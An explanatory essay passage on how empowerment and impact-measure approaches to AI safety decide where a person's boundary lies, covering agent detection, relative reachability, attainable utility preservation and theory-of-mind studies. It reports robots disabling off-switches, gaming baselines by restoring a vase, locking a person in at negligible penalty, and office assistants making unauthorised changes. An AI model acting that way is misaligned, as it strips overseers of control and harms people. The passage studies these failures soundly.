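Intervening on people's surroundings is also much harder than moving cheese. Another example in the paper is a system that recommends content and learns from its users' clicks. To test whether it is steering users' opinions, an experimenter would have to change how people's opinions respond to what they see, retrain the system, and check whether its recommendations changed. This is feasible with simulated users but would be difficult and probably unethical with real ones.

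Someone must first choose the variables and decide which of them are mechanisms. In a comment on a forum post introducing *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), the researcher Ryan Carey objected that the paper doesn't explain how to do this for a physical system. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution.

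Everitt also pointed out that a repeated task supplies a natural division. For example, a program that plays slot machines chooses a machine in each round by a rule that depends on earlier payouts. Averaging over the earlier rounds leaves a direct link between two mechanisms, from how the machines pay out to how the program chooses. This works less well for people, who may change their whole approach after one surprise. Everitt considers the work valuable mainly for clarifying concepts, and the existence of a practical algorithm "almost irrelevant". Clarifying concepts is a reasonable aim for a theory of agency, but an assistant that has to find a person in a room needs a practical algorithm.

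### From a decision to an empowerment calculation

A decision variable is a good candidate for an actuator, and the test filters out some false ones. For example, a robot using the test would not count a mannequin among the people to protect, because a mannequin never adapts. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) shows why empowerment needs such a filter. In one of its simulations, an outside schedule determines what happens. Empowerment is 1 bit if the modeller treats the schedule as the agent's action, but 0 if the schedule is treated as part of the surroundings. The formula allows either choice. Kenton and colleagues' test would reject the schedule as the agent's action, because a fixed schedule stays the same when its signals start to have different effects.

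The test can also exclude someone who should be on the list. A patient under anaesthetic doesn't adapt to anything, so a designer relying on the test would need a separate rule to keep such patients on the list until they wake.

Finding the decision does not determine what the agent senses. If the mouse senses its position, its empowerment is 0.19 bits, the capacity of a channel that fails a quarter of the time. If it senses only whether it got the cheese, its empowerment is 0.12 bits, even though the decision and the utility are the same.

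The procedure does help somewhat with sensors. It identifies what information an agent has when it makes a decision by imposing a rule that makes the decision depend on everything the agent can observe. For example, one might test whether a person can see a lamp by asking them to raise a hand whenever it comes on. If the mouse saw where it had landed and then chose again, the procedure would identify its position as information for the second choice, and that position could serve as the sensor reading for the first. However, the modeller still decides how finely the position variable distinguishes places and which options D contains. If D omits staying in the middle, the mouse appears to have only two options even if it could have stayed there.

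The procedure doesn't supply a persistence condition either. If someone secretly replaced the mouse with another that had learned the same rule, D would respond to the ice and the cheese exactly as before, and the procedure would still report one agent.

Tsiokos offers a partial test of persistence. It starts with coarse labels that leave out some of a system's details. For each label x, a program randomises the hidden details, runs the system for a set number of steps, and records the most common label at the end as E(x). The labels behave like stable objects if applying E a second time changes nothing, so the test measures the share of labels for which E(E(x)) differs from E(x). In Tsiokos's simulation, allowing the system to repair itself lowered this share from 1 to 0. The result depends on the labels, the number of steps and the system's behaviour, and the modeller specifies all three.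 The test also measures only whether a kind of object is stable, and doesn't determine whether a later object of that kind is the same individual.

### One agent or several

The choice of variables affects which things count as decisions. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint from which someone builds a thermometer that may or may not read correctly. Their procedure gives three different results, depending on which variables the model includes.

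| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

All three are reasonable descriptions of the same events, but the thermometer is a decision in one, a utility in another and neither in the third.

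The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. Actor-critic programs, a common design in reinforcement learning, have one part that chooses actions (the actor) and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring (the critic). The actor tries to get a high prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, neither of which directly pursues reward, while a coarser model contains one agent that does.

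Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) proved in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that the coarser model is valid, meaning that a change made in the detailed model has the same summarised result as the corresponding change in the coarse one. Because anything counts as an agent if its supposed goal is satisfied equally by every outcome, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two situations. Under certain conditions on how the coarse model summarises the detailed one, parts that never adapt cannot form a non-trivial agent. This should rule out a row of simple solar panels, which blanket-based detection had reported as one agent.

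Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well a group can be modeled as a single agent. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the results by treating each country as an agent with its own goals. When each country adopted its median vote, these predictions had 88.6% less error than assuming that nothing would change. They had 95.0% less error under a voting scheme that uses payments to encourage honesty, but 9.3% more when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country.

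This gives a designer evidence about which groupings predict behaviour well, but it doesn't determine whom an assistant should empower. Suppose three citizens vote by majority on whether to close a road. Treated as one agent, they can bring about either outcome, so they have 1 bit of empowerment. If two of them are certain to vote for closing it, the third has 0 bits. An assistant that preserved the group's empowerment would have no reason to notice that the third citizen has no influence on the outcome.

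Other researchers have adopted the definition without the detection procedure. For example, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its concept of "functional agency" on the definition.

### The cost of trying every labelling

In one online discussion, somebody proposed that a superintelligent AI should give every being as much agency as possible while preventing anyone from reducing anyone else's. A commenter recognised this as empowering others, and objected that nobody has worked out how to identify the agents in a chunk of matter. Without a way to do that, the AI might maximise the agency of something other than the beings its designers meant. The commenter hoped that further research like Kenton and colleagues' would solve the problem.

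Brute-force search is not a practical way to find an agent's boundary. If a program has to label each variable as internal, sensory, active or external, 20 variables allow 4²⁰ labellings, or about 1.1 trillion. At a million per second, checking them all would take nearly 13 days. With 30 variables it would take about 36,500 years, and a description of a room could easily need thousands. The program would also need a standard for choosing the best labelling, and choosing the one with the highest empowerment wouldn't work because that favours ever larger agents.

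Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids this search by testing variables in pairs. zac_kenton estimated that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables. Twenty variables and their 20 mechanisms make a manageable 1,560 ordered pairs. But in the basic version, confirming that one has no effect on another means trying every combination of settings of the other 38 variables and mechanisms. If each has only two settings, that is about 275 billion combinations for a single pair. More efficient methods exist, but they usually require further assumptions about the system.

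zac_kenton also suggested combining variables to reduce their number, and expected that this would usually preserve whether a system contains any agents, though not how many. An assistant that has to protect particular people needs the number as well.

### If agency depends on a frame

The commenter's problem may have no single solution. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues start from a definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires first making a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

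- **The boundary.** An observer has to decide what is inside the agent, as with the person and the phone.
- **The causal variables.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, one could describe falling as the wall's action, although the energy came from the ball. Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues here, because what their procedure identifies as a decision depends on the variables in the model.
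- **What counts as a goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs some principle for dismissing such goals.
- **What counts as adapting.** A working thermostat responds differently to cold and warm rooms, so it adapts if any change in output counts. If only a change in its rule counts, it doesn't. Kenton and colleagues' definition makes the second choice.

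The thermometer example supports the need to choose but, as in the three-cell room, this doesn't make the choices arbitrary. We can describe a rock as having a goal, but that doesn't make the description as good as any other. Abel and colleagues mention one possible standard, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we should treat something as an agent when doing so helps explain or predict it, but they leave open which standards are defensible.

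*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If a system is an agent only because an outside agent has drawn its boundary, then another agent must have drawn the outside agent's boundary, and so on without end. This is a problem for a theory of what agency is, but it doesn't prevent measurement, since an experimenter can decide where a mouse's boundary lies without first defining their own.

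Empowerment is still meaningful even though it depends on a frame. Speed depends on a frame too. A driver is at rest relative to the car and may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the road, yet speed limits work because everyone understands that they refer to speed relative to the road. A few months after arguing that agency depends on a frame, Abel and colleagues published *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, in which they fixed an interface and could then prove theorems about empowerment.

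The comparison with speed fails in one respect that matters for safety. At everyday speeds, two observers who disagree about how fast two cars are going still agree on how quickly one is catching up with the other. With empowerment, even the comparison between two plans can depend on where the observer draws the agent's boundary. In the three-cell room, moving the boundary reversed the ranking of the two plans, and the mathematics gives no way to convert one comparison into the other.

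Dennett's standard may not settle whether the phone counts as part of the person, because a model of the room can predict the same movements and lights either way. The choice still rests on a judgement about what matters to the person. Stating the frame openly at least lets other people challenge that choice. For example, someone who reads that a care robot measures only position can object that its patients also need to be able to call for help.

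## Impact measures that never identify another agent

A designer who can't settle where people's boundaries lie could try an impact measure, which penalizes an AI system for changing what it can still reach or achieve in its environment. The system would then avoid destroying options in general, rather than preserve the options of particular people. The best-known impact measures use only the system's own actions, which its designer already knows, and treat people as part of the environment.

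An early proposal was to penalise any change to the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that an agent with such a penalty would also resist changes from every other source, including other agents. A better penalty has to separate the agent's own effects from other changes.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at each step:

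reward for the task − β × d(x; x′)

Here x is the present state, x′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To define d, they first define how easily the robot can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of the expected value of γᴺ

N is the number of steps the journey takes, and π is the robot's policy. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97. With γ = 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

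d(x; x′) = average over y of max(R(x′; y) − R(x; y), 0)

A box-pushing test shows why the average matters. A robot has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A longer route leaves the box movable. Neither route lets the robot restore the exact starting arrangement, because it ends up on the other side of the box. A penalty for irreversibility alone is therefore the same for both routes, and the robot takes the shorter one. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner route, which rules out more states, so the robot takes the longer route.

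Relative reachability resembles the robot's own empowerment, which in a deterministic world depends on how many states the robot can reach. But relative reachability penalises the loss of a reachable state even if the robot gains another and its empowerment stays the same.

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines:

- **The starting state.** In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a human, who eats it. Eating removes every option that involves the sushi, so a robot with this baseline took the dish off the belt.
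- **Inaction from the start.** The human would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot left it alone. In another test, the robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. In the baseline the vase was broken, so the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back.
- **Stepwise inaction.** This compares the present with what would have happened if the robot had skipped only its last action. It avoided both problems. To catch delayed effects, the calculation also follows both states forward while the robot does nothing.

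The restaurant program has no concept of a person. The baseline protects the meal only because the meal would have happened without the robot.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals, each of which assigns a reward to every state. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total discounted reward the robot could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty is

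Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the robot maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its task. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 if the robot does nothing and 8 and 7 if it acts. The penalty is 3 out of 16, or 0.19. With λ = 0.67, the value in most of their tests, acting costs the robot 0.13.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in ability as well as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage a robot from preventing its own shutdown. A robot that does so keeps abilities it would otherwise lose. They tested the method in five small grid worlds.

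| What the robot should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| bumping into a pacing human | fails | passes | passes |
| disabling its off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| blocking a pallet on its way to a human | passes | passes | passes |

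The version of relative reachability in this comparison used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test if it used their design choices instead. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

Both formulas maximise over what the robot could do next. People appear only in the rules for how the world responds, so neither formula includes a person's actuators or sensors.

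### Future tasks and larger worlds

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) gave the approach a clearer rationale in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because someone may later want the robot to do something else in the same place. The robot therefore gets an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, but only those it could also have completed after doing nothing. If a task would take n steps from the present state and n′ steps from that baseline, it adds the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′ to the reward. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

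The robot removed the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, a robot rewarded for reversibility got both boxes stuck, while the future-task robot got neither stuck. A puzzle with three boxes was too large for the exact method. A robot using an approximation caused about one side effect per episode in that puzzle, compared with three for a robot without the extra reward.

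The same paper rejects the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the stepwise baseline already includes the broken vase and gives the robot no reason to close the door. Comparing with inaction from the start does give it a reason.

Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation, since a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs of states. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* (2020) reports that attainable utility preservation can work in larger simulated worlds using a single auxiliary goal, which a program learned without labels.

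### A robot with the key

A person is in a bedroom that opens onto a hall, and the hall leads to a kitchen. In two steps the person can end up in any of the three rooms, so their empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A robot in the hall locks the bedroom door and keeps the key. The person can now reach only the bedroom, so their empowerment is 0 bits.

The robot has lost almost nothing, because it can unlock the door in one step and then do anything it could before. If γ is 1, its relative reachability penalty is zero. If γ is 0.99, the extra step lowers the reachability of each state by at most 1%, so the penalty is at most 0.01 out of a maximum of 1.

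Attainable utility preservation gives almost the same result. With γ = 0.996, as in Turner and colleagues' tests, one extra step changes the value of any auxiliary goal by at most about 0.4%. With λ = 0.67, the robot's penalty for locking the door is less than 0.003, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing its task. The robot will probably lock the person in if doing so makes its task noticeably easier.

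Suppose instead that the robot has no key and the door locks itself when shut. Once the door shuts, the robot can no longer reach any state in which the door is open.

| Situation | Relative reachability penalty (γ = 1) | Person's empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| door open | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| door locked, robot has the key | 0 | 0 bits |
| door locked, robot has no key | at least 0.5, if the door is open in half of all states | 0 bits |

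The person is equally stuck in both locked rooms, but the penalty depends on whether the robot could let them out.

The choice of baseline matters only a little. With the stepwise baseline, the robot has no reason to unlock a door it has locked, because the door would stay locked if the robot did nothing. With relative reachability at γ = 0.99 and a baseline of inaction from the start, the robot is penalized by up to 0.01 at every step until it unlocks the door, and this could add up over a long confinement. But that combination also made the robot put the vase back on the belt.

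In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham observe that both methods measure what an action rules out "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability". Their own measure of power would register the locked door, but it needs a list of which humans to count.

### When the robot's own options protect people

Defenders of impact measures can reply that harming people usually also changes what the robot can do. The test with the pacing human supports this. Contact with the robot removed the human from the grid for good, so the robot could no longer reach any state in which the human was present. Robots with random auxiliary goals avoided the human without any rule about people.

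A richer set of auxiliary goals would not protect the person in the bedroom, however. The 0.4% limit applies to each auxiliary goal, so it also applies to a thousand of them together. Even a goal such as "the person is in the kitchen" hardly loses value, because the robot can still achieve it by unlocking the door and letting the person walk there. Lowering γ would increase the penalty for a one-step delay, but Turner and colleagues found that low values also lead to heavy penalties for ordinary movement.

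The indirect protection works when the robot itself can't undo the harm. If the person in the bedroom needs medicine within the hour, and the robot's model predicts that they will die if the door stays locked, locking it can incur a large penalty. The calculation has to extend far enough into the future to include the death, and the state variables have to record whether the person is alive.

For an impact measure to penalize a harm, the harm must also be absent from the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, and injuring a passenger wouldn't either. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the baseline in this literature is a reference for measuring impact, not a standard of good performance.

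Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, so a robot that found the key on a table would be penalised for picking it up if the key gave it new options. This discourages a robot from acquiring power over people, but not from using power that its designer has already given it. As robots get better at undoing their own actions, fewer harms are irreversible for them, so the indirect protection weakens.

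### Bringing other people's values back in

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) object in *Be Considerate* that these methods consider only the agent's own future abilities. In one of their simulations, two agents each needed the only key to a factory. When the first agent cared only about its own reward, it left with the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's to −33. When the first agent also received a fraction of the other's reward, it returned the key if that fraction exceeded 1/90. The first agent had no impact penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether one would have made it return the key.

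For cases where others act after the robot has finished, Alamdari and colleagues suggest a reward that names no one:

α₁ × (robot's own reward) + γ α₂ × Σ P(V) V(s′)

The robot receives the second term only when it finishes, in state s′. Each V is a value function, an estimate of someone's future reward, and P(V) is its probability. The robot doesn't need to know how many agents there are or what actions they have.

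But the value functions already contain much of that information. A value function for a person without a key gives a locked bedroom a low value, while one for the robot does not. Whoever supplies the functions has to know, or learn from behaviour, what people in that position can do. Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain realistic value functions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also considers other agents, combining a penalty for side effects with theory of mind, the ability to model what others think and want.

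A recent extension of attainable utility preservation replaces the robot's own abilities with outside judgements. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, simple rules or anything else that gives an action a score q. The penalty has a familiar form:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where a₀ is a cautious default action. The weight λ adjusts itself after each action. It rises if the action caused a violation and falls slightly if not, so that violations settle at a rate the user has chosen. With a target of 5%, one violation raises λ as much as 19 safe actions lower it. In a modified test of programming ability, weak overseers successfully constrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. In a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's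 reward.

Such a system could detect the locked bedroom if one overseer scored how many rooms the person can reach. Computing that score requires knowing who is in the bedroom and what they can do. If an overseer scored only the robot's abilities, the score would barely change when the bedroom was locked.

### What the state variables decide

An assistant that preserves the power of listed people can waste effort on a mistakenly listed mannequin or sacrifice a visitor who is missing from the list. An impact measure avoids both mistakes because it has no list. It also needs no rule about whether someone is still the same person later, since a death is just a change that the robot can't reverse. But it doesn't distinguish a person's loss from any other change, and it gives the robot no reason to free someone who was already trapped.

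The designer still has to choose the state variables. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan noted that a robot could never restore every air molecule to its old position, so a usable description must omit most details. Krakovna replied that the description should be as coarse as possible while still recording the differences people care about. She thought an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. She hoped a robot trained on tasks from people would learn suitable variables, but she had not tried this.

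This choice affects how much protection a person gets. Suppose the robot describes the world with yes-or-no variables and can at first reach every combination of them. Permanently fixing one variable makes half the combinations unreachable, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 0.5, even if one variable records a scratch on the floor and another records that a person is alive. If ten variables describe the person and death permanently fixes all of them, the penalty is 0.999. If no variables describe the person, the penalty for the death is zero.

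So part of the boundary problem remains. The designer still has to decide which differences count and how finely to record them, which is the same kind of decision as choosing the resolution of a person's sensors, though there is no need to specify which variables belong to a person or which of those are actuators and sensors. Even if the designer chose well, the robot would not detect the harm in the locked bedroom, because it would be measuring its own ability to change the recorded variables.

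Some recent proposals for software agents have the same weakness. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by how reversible they are, and cites relative reachability as a precedent. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a contract that lists the parts of the outside world that matter, such as financial ledgers and security permissions. An action has a side effect if, compared with doing nothing, it changes one of these in a way the agent can't freely and instantly reverse by itself within the contract's time and cost limits. Suppose an office assistant removes a colleague's access to a shared folder but keeps its own administrator rights. The assistant could restore the access at once, so by this definition the removal has no side effect, even though the colleague can't open the folder.

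*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead judges office assistants by whether they made changes the user had not authorised. Across 201 tasks, 11 leading models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. By this standard, removing the colleague's access counts as damage if the user didn't authorise it, even if the assistant could easily restore it. The benchmark can apply this standard without identifying the colleague as an agent, because it specifies what the user has authorised in each task.

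## A person with a phone: will a capable AI draw the boundary where people do?

An impact measure avoids the boundary problem by leaving people out of the calculation. Designers may instead hope to keep people in it without specifying where each person ends, because a capable AI will learn what a person is, much as children do. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, defends a version of this hope.

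### Cannell's case for empowering others

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that plans far ahead can serve people's goals by raising their empowerment, even if those goals change.

The AI would first learn a model of the world that predicts the results of its plans. Each predicted future contains the AI and other agents. A selfish AI finds itself in these futures and passes its own state to a module that estimates empowerment, while an altruistic AI passes people's states to the same module. Cannell concludes that the two designs differ little, and that nearly every technical objection to the altruistic one applies equally to the selfish one.

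Cannell accepts that computing another agent's empowerment "first requires locating agent X in the predicted future world states". A selfish AI needs a realistic model of itself anyway, for example to foresee that someone might unplug the wire that carries its outputs. Cannell expects the AI to use this self-model as a template for modelling others, as chess players do when they predict an opponent's move by asking what they would do in the opponent's place.

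The two designs are less alike at the boundary. An AI can find out what it controls by sending signals and watching what moves, but it can't find out what a person controls this way, because it can't send signals along that person's nerves. Its self-model may also be a poor template for a human body, since Cannell expects large AI systems to have many separate streams of input and output.

Cannell also points out that empowerment can count actions nobody would know how to choose. You could type strings of characters today that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple channel-capacity calculation counts that money as practically yours. Cannell suggests counting only the actions an agent could realistically work out. To do this for another person, the AI needs to know what that person knows.

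Cannell says that how broadly such an AI recognises agents determines whether it would also empower animals, dead people or fictional beings. He thinks agency is fairly easy to recognise, and that a broad concept of it is probably more robust. An AI with a narrow list of people to empower might try to end human reproduction.

### Atoms, bodies and phones

In 2022 a commenter challenged Cannell on where the boundary lies, arguing that an AI could predict human behaviour without using our idea of a person. It could model people as collections of atoms, as mechanisms that keep their oxygen and water in balance, or as parts of a society that grows like an organism, or it could treat "humans-plus-clothes-and-cell-phones" as the agents. "Empowerment" means something different in each model, because each has its own agent and set of actions. The commenter concluded that an AI wouldn't share our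 notion of whom to empower by default, and that designers couldn't add concern for people after the AI had learned to model the world some other way.

Cannell replied that these alternatives are concepts people express in language, whereas brains model other people by simulating them. Empathy and altruism existed long before anyone had the concept of an atom. Cannell was describing a future AI built and trained like a brain, with its own modules for planning and empathy, and expected such an AI to model people as people do.

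The commenter then conceded much of this. They agreed that evolution reliably gives animals some understanding of other minds, and that an AI trained in a world like that of our ancestors would probably draw the boundary around humans roughly where we do. But they said a different environment or learning algorithm could produce a different understanding. They also denied that the alternative models need language, because using a model feels like simply seeing the world. For example, someone who says that birds fly south to avoid winter has already used a human concept, winter, to describe what birds want.

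The commenter still expected trouble with values, since an AI could miss whole aspects of them or make distinctions we wouldn't. The commenter thought empowerment was less likely to vary between learners, and no longer saw failure to find the right concept as the main worry. Cannell agreed that values might be hard to learn, and acknowledged an AI pursuing human empowerment might keep people alive and wealthy without caring enough about their suffering.

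Cannell's reply requires the AI to learn in a sufficiently brain-like way in a sufficiently familiar world. It also requires the AI's empowerment module to use the human concept of a person rather than another concept in the same network, and that concept to be precise enough to determine a person's actions and sensors. The original objection assumes that several ways of dividing up the world predict it about equally well, so that training doesn't favour ours. Neither side was discussing language models, which learn from human writing. That writing uses the human concept of a person throughout, which is a separate reason to expect language models to acquire it.

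The researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that having the concept of empowerment would be enough. Byrnes has an everyday concept of it, but couldn't use it to work out how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. Byrnes also compared an AI that spends Monday gathering resources for a person with one that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry. Either might leave the person with more power from Tuesday onwards. Cannell answered that a superhuman AI could create wealth more effectively than a brainwashed human. That makes the brainwashing less likely, but it doesn't determine whether the brainwashed person would still be the same agent.

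### People whose limits are disputed

Even an AI that drew boundaries exactly as people do would meet cases on which people disagree. In a well-known example from 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that the notebook is part of his mind.

Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2021), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, use Markov blankets to defend this idea. They argue that a mind has nested boundaries at several scales, and that some of these include objects outside the body. They are answering the objection that perception and action separate a mind from its surroundings. The man has to look at his notebook to read it, so the notebook would be outside his mind. Chalmers later developed this objection, and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy has also used Markov blankets to defend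 it.

If Kirchhoff and Kiverstein are right, a person has several correct boundaries, and an assistant would still have to choose among them.

Whether a carpenter's chisel is inside or outside his boundary hardly affects his empowerment, just as the choice hardly mattered for the phone when the thumb could produce every signal. The notebook is similar as long as its owner writes every entry. If an assistant starts adding entries, the owner has the new information as soon as it is written down if the notebook is inside the boundary, but only after reading the page if it is outside.

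The choice of boundary matters more when a device can do things its user can't command. Suppose a prosthetic hand has eight grips, but the user's muscle signals can only tell it to open or close, and its software picks the grip. The user's empowerment is 1 bit if the muscle signals are the actuator and 3 bits if the hand is. An update that removes four grips and lets the user choose among the other four makes it 2 bits either way. That update raises empowerment if the boundary lies at the muscles and lowers it if the hand is part of the person.

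A brain implant that steadies a tremor by adjusting its own current raises the same question. An assistant that retunes the current to steady the hand has improved the person's surroundings if the current is part of them, but has taken control of part of the person if the current is one of the person's own actuators.

The difference is greatest for people who use AI agents to act for them. Suppose someone receives ten offers each day, each of which lapses unless somebody accepts it, and has time to consider only the first three. An assistant could let a software agent decide on all ten, leaving the person one switch that cancels everything it accepted that day. Or it could have the software agent follow whichever of 64 standing instructions the person selects, each with a different result. Every evening, the person and the software agent both see which offers went through.

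| Plan | Person alone | Person and software agent |
|---|---|---|
| leave the offers to the person | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| let the software agent decide | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| make the software agent follow the person's instructions | 6 bits | 10 bits |

Letting the software agent decide harms the person considered alone, who goes from eight possible outcomes to two, but helps the larger agent, which goes from eight to 1,024. Withdrawing the software agent's access later would give the person back 2 bits and take 7 from the larger agent.

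The second and third plans also tie under the larger boundary, because the empowerment calculation treats the software agent's choices as freely settable. Whether the software agent obeys the person therefore makes no difference to an assistant using that boundary. The third plan is at least as good as the others under both boundaries, so here too an assistant could pick it without deciding on a boundary.

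*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* describes delegation as moving the user's boundary inwards, because the user stops controlling some variables and stops attending to others. It also notes that relieving people of a task reduces their freedom with respect to that task. Someone who thinks tools extend the mind could describe the same delegation as moving the boundary outwards to include the software agent.

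### What models have learned about other agents

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about whether AI models represent people as separate agents. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked language models what one character believes a container holds. They studied 80 stories for which the models answered correctly.

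Researchers found that Llama-3-70B internally labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance and links the three labels. In one example, the correct answer was coffee. The researchers then replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run on another story, taken at the stage where it carries the answer's label. The model switched to beer, the drink that had that label in the original story. If the text says that one character can see the other, the model also looks up what the observed character did and updates its representation of the observer's beliefs.

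Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested models on sentences such as "Carol sees Anna but not Ben" after Anna and Ben had painted a cup different colours. In 99% of cases, changing whom Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief. Models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) couldn't reliably adjust their answers this way, but models with 7 billion could.

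So these models keep one character's knowledge separate from another's and from the facts, but the stories name the characters, so the models never have to identify them. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) makes the related point that such tests use a predetermined vocabulary for describing a situation. An alien looking at a painting of the same scene would probably divide it very differently, relying more on geometric shapes.

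Models do worse when they have to list what everyone in a story believes. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 895 short stories. It compared each model's list with a reference list from another model, chosen by checking candidates against human annotations. The best score was 61.6 out of 100, on a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect beliefs. When models were given the beliefs and asked whether the information was private, shared or public, they were right 56–75% of the time. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while the character was absent.

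An assistant that made this mistake could overestimate someone's empowerment. If it wrongly thinks a visitor saw where the spare key is, it will count leaving the house among the visitor's options, even though the visitor can't get out.

Models also misjudge what people can do. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked more than 20 models to predict how hard exam questions were for real students. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28, where 1 means the same order of difficulty and 0 means no relationship. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Advanced models overestimated the students' abilities, and models agreed more with one another than with the student data. GPT-5's score rose to 0.47 when the researchers averaged its predictions with those it made when told to imagine students of different abilities.

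This is evidence against using a self-model as a template. Questions that were hard for students were often easy for the models, and telling a model to answer as a weak student did little to change that. An assistant with the same bias would credit people with options they can't use. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, tested language models that controlled a robot and a simulated human on 1,000 household tasks. Letting each agent see what the other was doing reduced wasted effort with all four models. But when a model also had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own, the success rate fell in 15 of 16 comparisons. Even with complete information about the house, the two Llama models named the wrong type of action more than half the time. The prediction instructions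 listed the partner's possible actions, so the models didn't have to discover what the partner could do.

These failures don't prove that the models lack a suitable concept, because a model can have one and not use it. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), models with near-perfect scores on basic questions about other minds often fail to apply that knowledge when they act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the good scores often disappear after simple changes to the questions. An assistant has to use its concept of a person reliably in its plans, which is harder than answering questions about a story.

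Images come closer to the original problem because the people in them aren't labeled. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 15 image-processing networks and 30 larger models on the rules by which people group shapes into objects. Some of the larger models were accurate and grouped shapes as people do, but many didn't. Two systems can give identical answers after dividing an image in different ways, so accuracy alone doesn't show that a model divides it as a person would.

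### Moving the decision into training

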